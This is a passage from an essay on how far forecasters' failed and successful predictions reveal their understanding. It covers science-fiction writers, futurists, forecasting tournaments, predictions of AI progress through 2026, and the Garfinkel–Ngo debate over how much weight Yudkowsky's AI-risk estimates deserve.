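All three had scientific or technical training, and Asimov taught biochemistry at a university. Even so, he and Clarke were wrong slightly more often than they were right. Ten failed predictions would be very weak evidence that Clarke lacked understanding, because we should expect that many from anyone who makes a few dozen predictions of this kind. We have a rough failure rate for informed people on hard, long-range questions, somewhere above 50%, but we can't compare it with the rate for uninformed people because nobody graded their predictions under the same rules.

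### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky judged the three writers "fine" overall. He considered Asimov impressive, Clarke solid, and Heinlein not serious. In the same year, Dan Luu looked at eleven forecasters, counting Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s as one, and formed a much lower opinion of futurists.

Luu took eight forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Those who had made enough clear predictions scored between about 0% and 10%. Patrick Dixon, who wrote *Futurewise*, did best at 10%, while Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Since none of the eight had done well, Luu added three whom he remembered as accurate. The software engineer Steve Yegge got half of his nine predictions right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets. Microsoft's leaders had predicted in memos that the web browser would become a more important platform than any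 operating system, but they gave no dates, so Luu couldn't score them.

Luu concludes that accurate forecasters know their subject deeply and examine their own mistakes closely, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely knew. If he is right, this supports premise 3, because forecasters with bad records would also tend to understand their subjects poorly.

Luu's comparison can't show how often deep knowledge leads to accuracy, because he chose the good forecasters for their accuracy. One of them has only nine predictions, and another has no score. Caplan doesn't fit the pattern, because he wins mainly by taking the safe side of bets that other people shouldn't have offered. Luu himself mentions a counterexample in Ballmer, who dismissed the iPhone despite having information about as good as his predecessors at Microsoft had.

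Luu's better evidence comes from reading the reasons that forecasters gave. In 1998, Dixon correctly predicted that people who were serious about their data would back it up online. He argued that copying a workstation's disk would take thousands of floppy disks. But removable disks with fifty times the capacity of a floppy were already common, and so was backup tape. People moved to online backup because it was convenient. Dixon's score went up even though he had misunderstood the subject, and counting only correct predictions would not have revealed this.

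Some of the disagreement with Karnofsky is about grading. Luu was as strict with the others as with Kurzweil, whereas Arb gave full marks to some very loose statements, including a passage about computers in professional sport made up only of questions. Counting all of Arb's ambiguous cases as wrong would lower Asimov from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. These rates are still far above 10%, and Luu accepts that the three writers did significantly better than the futurists he graded, even after a stricter count of near misses.

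Most of the disagreement must be about what the numbers are for. Karnofsky was replying to people who think long-range forecasting is hopeless. He believes that AI could make this the most important century in history, and if forecasts like that come true even a third or half of the time, people should take them seriously. A record of 44% is good enough to justify preparing for what the forecasts describe. Luu wanted to know whose methods to rely on, and a person who is usually wrong and always sounds certain is no use for that, so the same record can be too poor to justify believing the forecasts.

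They also disagree about whether today's AI forecasters are better. Karnofsky points out that they spend thousands of hours on their reports, consider counterarguments and state probabilities, none of which the science fiction writers did. Luu replies that a probability is only as good as the knowledge behind it. He criticises one report whose estimate of the chance of transformative AI this century ran from 34% to 88%, depending mostly on how much cheaper computing would get, and the person who estimated that was not an expert on chips. Luu seems right, but he objects to the report's reasoning rather than to a failed forecast, so people could have made the same objection on the day the report came out.

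His case against the futurists is fair. Someone who writes about phones, medicine, economics and space, and gets nearly all of it wrong, probably doesn't understand most of those subjects. But a specialist's wrong predictions about her own subject don't justify the same conclusion.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a better test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put the same questions to different kinds of people. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper about a later project, reports that most superforecasters had finished in the top 2% in a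 given year of a contest sponsored by an American intelligence agency.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
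| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little progress. The experts' figure for the olympiad was close to Christiano's 8%, and the superforecasters' was far below Yudkowsky's 16%. The four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, so the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

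The climate questions make it less certain that the experts did better on AI because they understood it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among the superforecasters and $3.50 among the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. People who work on a technology may simply expect more of it, as the founders of AI did in 1956, and so look insightful whenever their field happens to move fast.

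Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, even though the comparison used only experts' forecasts in their own fields. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Tetlock's experts and undergraduates showed much the same pattern. So a bad record on questions like these might distinguish a participant from a member of the public, but it wouldn't distinguish an AI researcher from a generalist who is good at forecasting.

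Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two rules that require no understanding: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the current trend will continue. Many questions favored these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

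The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on the more distant future to believe. They compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. So neither the worried nor the unworried can cite these results as evidence that better forecasters agree with them. The results also don't show that short-run accuracy is irrelevant to judging the long run, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

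### People who expected too little

Critics nearly always use failed predictions against people who expected too much. In AI, most of the recent failures have gone the other way.

In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers said when they expected AI to reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the field as a whole had got the pace "just right."

Some people still did well at predicting AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of that year. Most were junior people with some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

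| | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast may look worse than it was, because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct figure, they would have forecast about $19 billion.

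Other groups did much worse. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys the same people about AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes the panel as including AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Todd, who joined in August 2025, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above average, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

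The panel also underestimated the pace of progress on most other measures that Todd compared. Most members expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. But the panel was right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of the year, may be too high.

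The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, researchers surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median date they gave for AI solving an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

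If we assume the same chance of success every year, as we did for the earlier medians of 10 and 30 years, the survey's median implies about a 4% chance that AI would do this by September 2026. That assumption is crude, but forecasters with much more recent information weren't any closer. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

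A mistake that nearly all informed people make is almost no evidence that any one of them lacks understanding, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If we treated every failed prediction as a sign of poor understanding, we would have to conclude that more than half of those 1,000 researchers don't understand AI. Hardly anyone would accept that, and we shouldn't either. If most informed people in 1965 were optimists, the same reasoning should apply to an optimist of that time.

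Some people did foresee it. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who predicted something like it in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy." Marcus was confident and wrong, so this should count against him more than a vague doubt would. Schmidt deserves some credit, but people are quoting him because he was right, and we would need to see his other predictions before deciding how much he knew.

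Todd's overall ranking is more informative. The public and the superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. So the people closest to the work were the most accurate. Insiders also expected fast progress in 1961, but they were the most wrong then, and Pierce, a self-declared outsider, forecast better. Company leaders have information that others lack, such as results from unreleased models, which may explain their accuracy in 2025. But they also need investors, and would probably have made bold forecasts even if progress had been slow. A record from a period when AI moved quickly can't fully separate these two explanations.

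These misses are also highly correlated. Someone who underestimated the pace of AI in 2025 would have been wrong about mathematics, programming, task length and revenue, so ten wrong forecasts on a LEAP questionnaire may reflect only one or two mistakes.

Todd describes two errors in his forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put many of his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, and nearly all of those forecasts were too low. His approach was a reasonable way to treat an open question, and the misses don't show that he misunderstood the technology. The second error did come from a gap in his understanding of how AI scores improve. He hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so he treated early gains as small.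 He says that he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were better afterwards. A list of his failed predictions would not show which error had caused them.

Even a good forecaster will sometimes underestimate a technology. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checks ten predictions about the limits of AI that year. One prediction, made with 80% confidence, was that AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. It had failed by August. A well-calibrated forecaster would be wrong about one in five predictions made with that confidence, so we can learn almost nothing from this failure until we see how the other nine turned out.

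### From technology to politics

Kokotajlo became known as a forecaster for *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The essay describes, year by year, how he thought AI would develop. It is written as a story, so anyone grading it has to extract the predictions first.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) extracted 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marked them on Arb's scale. Nineteen were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. The share that was fully right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. Kokotajlo's average mark was well above Asimov's, but the comparison favors him because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. One person did the grading in about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after talking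 to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. One reader thought that a prediction marked wrong, that the hype would begin to fade in 2024, was exactly right.

The grader's impression, formed without counting, was that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society. Kokotajlo's own review fits this impression. He goes through the essay year by year in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had expected chatbots to start writing "notes to self" before answering, then to work in groups that check one another's output, and he had expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026, all of which happened. He had also predicted that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover the cost of training their models.

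He was wrong about politics and culture. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, and censorship so effective that liberals and conservatives would end up on separate versions of the internet. He says of the propaganda, "I think I basically missed this," but he still isn't sure how wrong he was, because people who run fake account networks don't publish their results. He also expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024, but most of them ran late and the shortage got worse.

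A few cases don't fit this division. He was right about one geopolitical development, that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, though Astral Codex Ten notes that he expected this in mid-2024 and it happened in late 2022. He was also right that AI wouldn't visibly raise economic growth by 2026. On the technical side, he correctly predicted that capable agents would arrive in 2025 but was wrong about how. He expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, but they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research. His score doesn't show this gap in his understanding, and he deserves credit for pointing it out.

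Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that a good record on technical questions about AI gives little reason to trust the same people on the political, economic and cultural questions that will matter more from now on. People like Kokotajlo earned their reputations when the important questions were technical, largely by taking trend lines seriously when others found the results absurd. But extending a trend line can't show how voters will respond to job losses, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo sees the same weakness in *AI 2027*, since its technical forecasts are roughly on track while its prediction that China would merge its AI efforts has failed.

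Two scenarios by overlapping authors are weak evidence, but other records show the same pattern. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all predicted what technology could do better than they predicted its effects on the economy and culture. Asimov scored 73% on the first and 32% on the second. The AI Digest group's forecasts were close on most of the tests but far off on revenue and public opinion. The pattern seems real, at least for people who are mainly interested in technology.

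Nardo's other evidence is less convincing. He thinks forecasts are becoming less precise, because *AI 2027* gives wide ranges of dates and two different endings, whereas the 2021 essay told a single story. But *AI 2027* goes month by month and contains far more numbers. Stating uncertainty openly improves the method and doesn't show that the forecasters know less than they did.

If politics is harder to forecast for everyone, Kokotajlo's errors about propaganda are only weak evidence that he understands politics badly. Many people who study politics for a living shared his fear in 2021. But his record contains no evidence that he understands politics well, and his successful forecasts about AI agents don't provide any.

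A forecaster's accuracy over one time span is also a poor guide to their accuracy over another. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo all human workers by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. A likely reason, given by Epoch AI, is that two people can agree on how fast test scores will rise but disagree on how much those scores mean for real work. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who co-founded an AI company, differ in roughly this way, and Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades off. Forecasts of next year's scores can't settle the dispute, because both sides may make the same forecasts.

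The newest forecasters are AI systems. Alexander reports that the best of them now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and they did significantly worse. The experts he spoke to think AI has since improved on conditional questions but still trails the best humans.

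Answers to conditional questions are hard to score when the condition is never met. The institute is trying to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times to measure the effect. They can then check whether an AI forecaster predicted it correctly.

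## Using a mixed record to decide whom to trust

Most people who need to know whom to trust about a technology can't run a tournament. They have a few striking successes, a few embarrassing failures and an argument about which ones matter. In 2022 people who work on the risks of AI had this argument about Yudkowsky. He had begun to say in public that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, suspected that trust in Yudkowsky was making some people more frightened than they needed to be. His case runs like this:

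1. Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and developed many of the first arguments for it, which is a reason to give his estimates extra weight.
2. At several points in his career he made dramatic, confident predictions about technology that failed or now look overconfident.
3. He doesn't seem to have learned from them.
4. His present estimate is another dramatic, confident prediction about technology.
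5. So the reasons for and against extra weight at least cancel out, and his estimates deserve no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject.

This conclusion is milder than that of the argument from failed predictions. Garfinkel recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments and doesn't say that Yudkowsky lacks understanding.

Two of the examples behind the second step are clear failures. In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, building things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010." He expected it to wipe out humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010."

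The third example is harder to judge because the prediction had several parts. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement that finds a few deep insights and writes an AI that can reprogram itself, and whose abilities then explode. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, and AI has since needed enormous amounts of both. The idea that a small team in a basement could do this looks badly wrong, but the idea that AI would speed up its own development looks better in late 2026 than it did when Garfinkel wrote. Hanson had failures too, including his praise in the same debate for Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

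Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. He later added reflections to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* explaining how he had picked them. He had read old papers and mailing lists and come away thinking that a dramatic belief had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind, realised that he couldn't show they were representative, and decided to say so instead of doing a full count.

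### The price of entry

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Garfinkel's conclusion was "transparently false." He argued that thinkers without such failures almost always lack them because they never made any big claims. He said that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting the weather and inevitably produces a mixed track record. He accepted that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but advised correcting for that and still giving a lot of weight to Yudkowsky's worldview, the connected set of beliefs behind his predictions.

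Ngo's first point is about likelihood ratios. Failures that nearly all pioneers share do little to distinguish the good ones from the bad. This removes evidence against Yudkowsky but doesn't provide evidence for him, since plenty of cranks have had the same failures.

The case for trusting Yudkowsky has to come from what he got right. Ngo points out that effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. That is good evidence only if his arguments or later events persuaded its members. If they just trusted him, they are like the guru's followers in Goldman's example, whose agreement adds no evidence. Garfinkel thinks trust played a large part, because a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky talked of dying "with dignity" caused a big reaction despite containing hardly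 any new arguments. Ngo has better evidence in a list Christiano published of where he agrees and disagrees with Yudkowsky. Christiano disagrees with him about a great deal, so his agreement is stronger evidence than a follower's.

Garfinkel answered that Ngo was defending a different claim, because Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker without being an unusually reliable source of probabilities. The physicist who first developed the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics, for example, wouldn't necessarily be the best judge today of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and people can be early because they are too confident before the evidence is in. People who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel's example is Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed the risks of AI, changed his view and wrote an analysis of his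 mistake.

The distinction seems right, but Yudkowsky's probabilities may still deserve some extra weight. Garfinkel himself thinks pioneers deserve somewhat more trust, other things being equal. In his later reflections, he conceded that his central claim was "importantly under-supported," because he had listed reasons on both sides without working out how to weigh them. He still believes the record shows a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

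### Old mistakes and present claims

Whether an old mistake should count today depends partly on the forecaster's age at the time. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology and not much older when he expected to build a superhuman AI by 2010. People have compared the first prediction to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replies that teenagers who write silly essays don't usually go on to found an institute and spend years acting on them. That is fair, but age still weakens Garfinkel's case, since the two clear failures are both from Yudkowsky's youth. The 2008 debate, when he was nearly 30, is the disputable example. Any critic of a man in his forties will have to rely on early predictions, because only old ones have had time to fail.

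It also matters whether the forecaster has admitted the mistake and understood it. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel isn't satisfied, because he remembers Yudkowsky mainly explaining why he had taken so long to see the danger of AI, not why he had been so sure about his dates. Yudkowsky does seem to have become more careful about dates. In a 2021 online discussion, he wrote that it wasn't easy to find non-obvious things he thought more than 75% likely, because the future isn't that easy to predict. He hasn't been as cautious about whether AI will kill everyone.

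As Garfinkel says, Yudkowsky's old claim about nanotechnology resembles his 2022 claim about AI. In both cases, he predicted that a new technology would probably kill everybody soon, and few other people agreed. The date he gave for nanotechnology was wrong, but his claim about what would happen afterwards remains untested because nobody has built the kind he had in mind. His 2022 claim is mostly about what will happen once someone builds a superhuman AI. The failed prediction is therefore good evidence that he can be far too sure of himself, but weaker evidence that he is wrong about the consequences of AI.

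Ngo's evidence has a similar gap. Yudkowsky was right, earlier than almost anyone, that advanced AI would matter and that its dangers deserved study. This is a good reason to listen when he says another danger deserves study, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 99%.

### Whether the exact numbers matter

Ngo thought the exact numbers seldom matter, because experts mainly help us decide which ideas to take seriously. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that this is true for researchers but not for people who have to make decisions now. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at about 99.99%. Preventing a pandemic that would end humanity achieves little if AI will end it anyway. Anyone who accepts 99.99% should therefore value such work at one ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without the danger from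 AI, while anyone who says 50% should value it at half, which is 5,000 times as much.

Ngo replied with a calculation about a different example of Shah's, an organisation that would try to fix Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could work more. Its value, Ngo said, depends mostly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Suppose that Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely and everyone else thinks it 10% likely. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and gives him 30% of the weight gets

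0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

A funder who gives him no special weight gets about 0.1. The organisation therefore looks roughly twice as valuable to the first funder, a small difference compared with a funder's other uncertainties. Shah thought this was a crazy way to work out value for money. By the same reasoning, if a project's supporters are 90% sure and a critic is 10% sure, the project could be at most nine times as good as the critic thinks.

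Each of them is right about a different kind of number. When advisers disagree about a probability, averaging their estimates limits the effect of an extreme one. If Yudkowsky's reported 99.99% probability of not surviving AI gets 30% of the weight and Shah's 50% gets the rest, the chance of survival is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35%. Pandemic work then loses 30% of the value Shah gives it, instead of nearly all of it. Shah's factor of 5,000 applies only to someone who trusts Yudkowsky completely.

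Averaging has the opposite effect when advisers disagree about how useful something is. Suppose one adviser says a project is worth 1,000 times as much as the alternative, and everyone else says the two are equal. Even if that adviser gets only 1% of the weight, the project's average value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 times that of the alternative. The funder would then give the project all the money because of an adviser it hardly trusts.

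Ngo's solution was to divide the budget instead of averaging the estimates, so that an adviser with 10% of the weight directs about 10% of the money. He developed the idea in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. Shah agreed that this was reasonable but pointed out that the weights still matter, since cutting someone's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget. Garfinkel's post was about what that weight should be, so Ngo's solution leaves his question open.

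### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's record gained a success in 2025, when an AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the probabilities that he and Christiano had given for the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%" without doing much research. Christiano started at 4%, then raised his figure to 8% after looking through ten years of past papers and finding that gold was easier to get than he remembered. He kept 4% for an AI solving the single hardest problem. Christiano later decided to treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, because he thought someone who wanted more credit for being right should have named a higher number beforehand.

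| | An AI wins gold | No AI wins gold |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 84% |
| Christiano | 8% | 92% |
| Evidence favours | Yudkowsky, 2 to 1 | Christiano, 1.1 to 1 |
| Trust in Yudkowsky's view, starting from 50% | 67% | 48% |

The last row assumes a reader who began with no opinion about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano had the better picture of AI. A reader who began by giving Yudkowsky a 20% chance of having the better picture should now give him 33%. Christiano did this calculation before the result. He said Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, and he himself would earn an eighth of a bit if none did. He later confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

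Even doubling the odds is probably too large an update. Christiano wrote that it would be reasonable "to just not update much," since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question and Christiano had never worked in the field. One reader suggested multiplying the odds by 1.05 instead, which would take someone from 50% to 51%. Yudkowsky also thought the event unlikely, putting the odds at about 5 to 1 against. Another reader put the probability at 30%, which would beat Yudkowsky's forecast by almost as much as his beat Christiano's. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only 2.3%, and Yudkowsky's forecast beats theirs by 7 to 1.

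The two AI systems that reached gold, from Google and OpenAI, solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Christiano was therefore right to treat solving the hardest problem as a separate and less likely achievement, but he earns no credit against Yudkowsky, who gave no probability for it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. This doesn't undermine the bet, because the question in 2022 was whether AI would be that good by 2025. If it already was before the contest, Yudkowsky's side was right slightly sooner.

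The result is also very weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, since accuracy on short-run questions hasn't so far helped us decide whose long-run views to believe. It may be more useful as evidence about AI itself. Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden leap in AI's abilities from 30% to 50%. A reader can raise their own probabilities in the same way without trusting Yudkowsky more.

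### When everyone trusts the best scorers

Ngo also worried about grading people on their stated probabilities because some people say what their own reasoning suggests, while others first adjust it towards what everybody else thinks. The second group will usually look better calibrated. If we trust them for that reason, we end up deferring to people who are deferring to others, and those with ideas of their own lose influence.

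Huang's simulation, in which scientists estimating the bias of a coin did worse when they listened to the colleagues with the best records, shows a related problem. The coin's chance of landing heads is one of six values: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Each scientist spreads their belief over the six. A round then goes like this:

1. Every scientist tosses the coin once and updates by Bayes' theorem, with some random error. The typical size of the error differs between scientists and never changes, so some are permanently better at reasoning from evidence.
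2. Every scientist looks at the rankings, which are based on average Brier scores for predicting earlier tosses, and picks the people at the top. The choosiest consult the top 5% and the least choosy the top half. In a group of 30, someone who consults the top 20% listens to six people.
3. Every scientist averages the opinions those people held after the previous round and mixes the average with their own.

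The mixture for each possible value of the coin is

new belief = c × own belief + (1 − c) × average belief of the people consulted

where c is fixed for each scientist at a random number between 0 and 1. Someone with c = 1 ignores everybody, and someone with c = 0 only copies. If c is 0.4, the scientist's own evidence supports 60% heads with probability 0.5, and the people consulted average 0.2, the new belief is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32.

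Huang ran this simulation 600 times, for 100 rounds each, and compared it with a version in which the scientists still ranked one another but never changed their beliefs to match. The scientists who listened to the top scorers were less accurate and much worse at recognising expertise. Huang measured this recognition by correlating how much others wanted to consult each scientist with how accurate that scientist's beliefs were. The correlation soon became strong when nobody listened to the top scorers, but stayed much weaker when scientists did listen.

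Once everyone has copied a few lucky early leaders, more tosses don't fix the rankings, because you can't use records to rank people who make nearly identical predictions. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.2100, and one who says 72% has 0.2104. It would take more than 8,000 tosses for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

The best remedy was the 50-round wait, which improved both accuracy and recognition. When the scientists began to listen, their ability to recognise the best among them jumped to the level of the non-listening group, then weakened as their opinions converged. Huang also tried having half the scientists choose at random whom to consult. This reduced the influence of the early leaders and improved accuracy and recognition a little, but some scientists ended up listening to bad reasoners. It is also hard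 to arrange in real life, because each scientist does better by consulting the top scorers.

A similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman gave much more encouraging results. Its scientists learn slowly whom to trust, see only the results of the people they consult, and can change how many people they listen to. So the harm in Huang's model comes from how quickly everyone acts on the rankings. The rankings would be useful to an outsider if the scientists didn't copy one another.

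Another important limitation of the model is that its scientists hear one another's conclusions but never see the tosses behind them, whereas real experts publish their data and arguments at least some of the time. If the scientists could pool their tosses, a lucky early leader would have little influence, because everyone could see how few tosses the leader's opinion rested on. Huang is cautious about applying the results to real science, where people work on different problems and the best of them also invent new hypotheses. But the danger seems real in a small, new field such as AI risk, where a few people became prominent early and there were hardly any settled predictions to judge them by.

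### What to do with a mixed record

One option for a reader faced with a forecaster's mixed record is to ignore the forecaster. This is reasonable when others know as much and have better records, or when the forecaster offers conclusions without reasons. The futurists whom Luu graded at 10% or less are good candidates, since a reader can easily find someone who knows more about medicine or phones. Ignoring Yudkowsky would make less sense, because many of the people a reader would consult instead work with arguments he developed.

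Discounting a forecaster's confidence works when the record is long enough to work out how much to discount. If the events someone calls "certain" happen 90% of the time, a listener can read "certain" as 90%. Nobody has a record like that for Yudkowsky. Ngo's halving was only an illustration, and applied to the olympiad it would have turned 16% into 8%, which was Christiano's figure and the worse forecast. It is safer to pull near-certainties towards the middle and leave moderate probabilities alone, but we still can't work out from Yudkowsky's record whether his 99% should become 90% or 20%.

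It makes sense to trust a forecaster only on some questions when their record differs by subject, as Kokotajlo's does between technology and politics. A reader of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* argued that most worldviews are "local", meaning they make strong predictions about a few things and hardly any about the rest. On that view, we should judge a person by their record on the questions their ideas bear on. Yudkowsky's record supports trusting him about which dangers deserve attention, but not about when a technology will arrive or how much computing power it will need.

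Using the arguments without the numbers is the best choice for anyone who has time to follow the arguments, or can find a critic who has. It suits Yudkowsky well, because he has explained his views at length and, as Garfinkel says, doesn't ask people to defer to him. It also avoids the copying in Huang's model, since each reader can check an argument separately. Garfinkel and Ngo at least agreed that people would learn more from Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements than from Garfinkel's post.

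Garfinkel suggests that people who still need an estimate of AI risk could use roughly the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on the subject, although that group may lean towards high estimates because worried people are more likely to join it. His own estimate in 2022 was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century. For some decisions, the gap between 5% and 99% makes no difference, because research on preventing a catastrophe could be worth funding at either figure. But the gap matters a great deal to a funder choosing between that research and pandemic prevention, and that funder shouldn't rely on any single forecaster's estimate.
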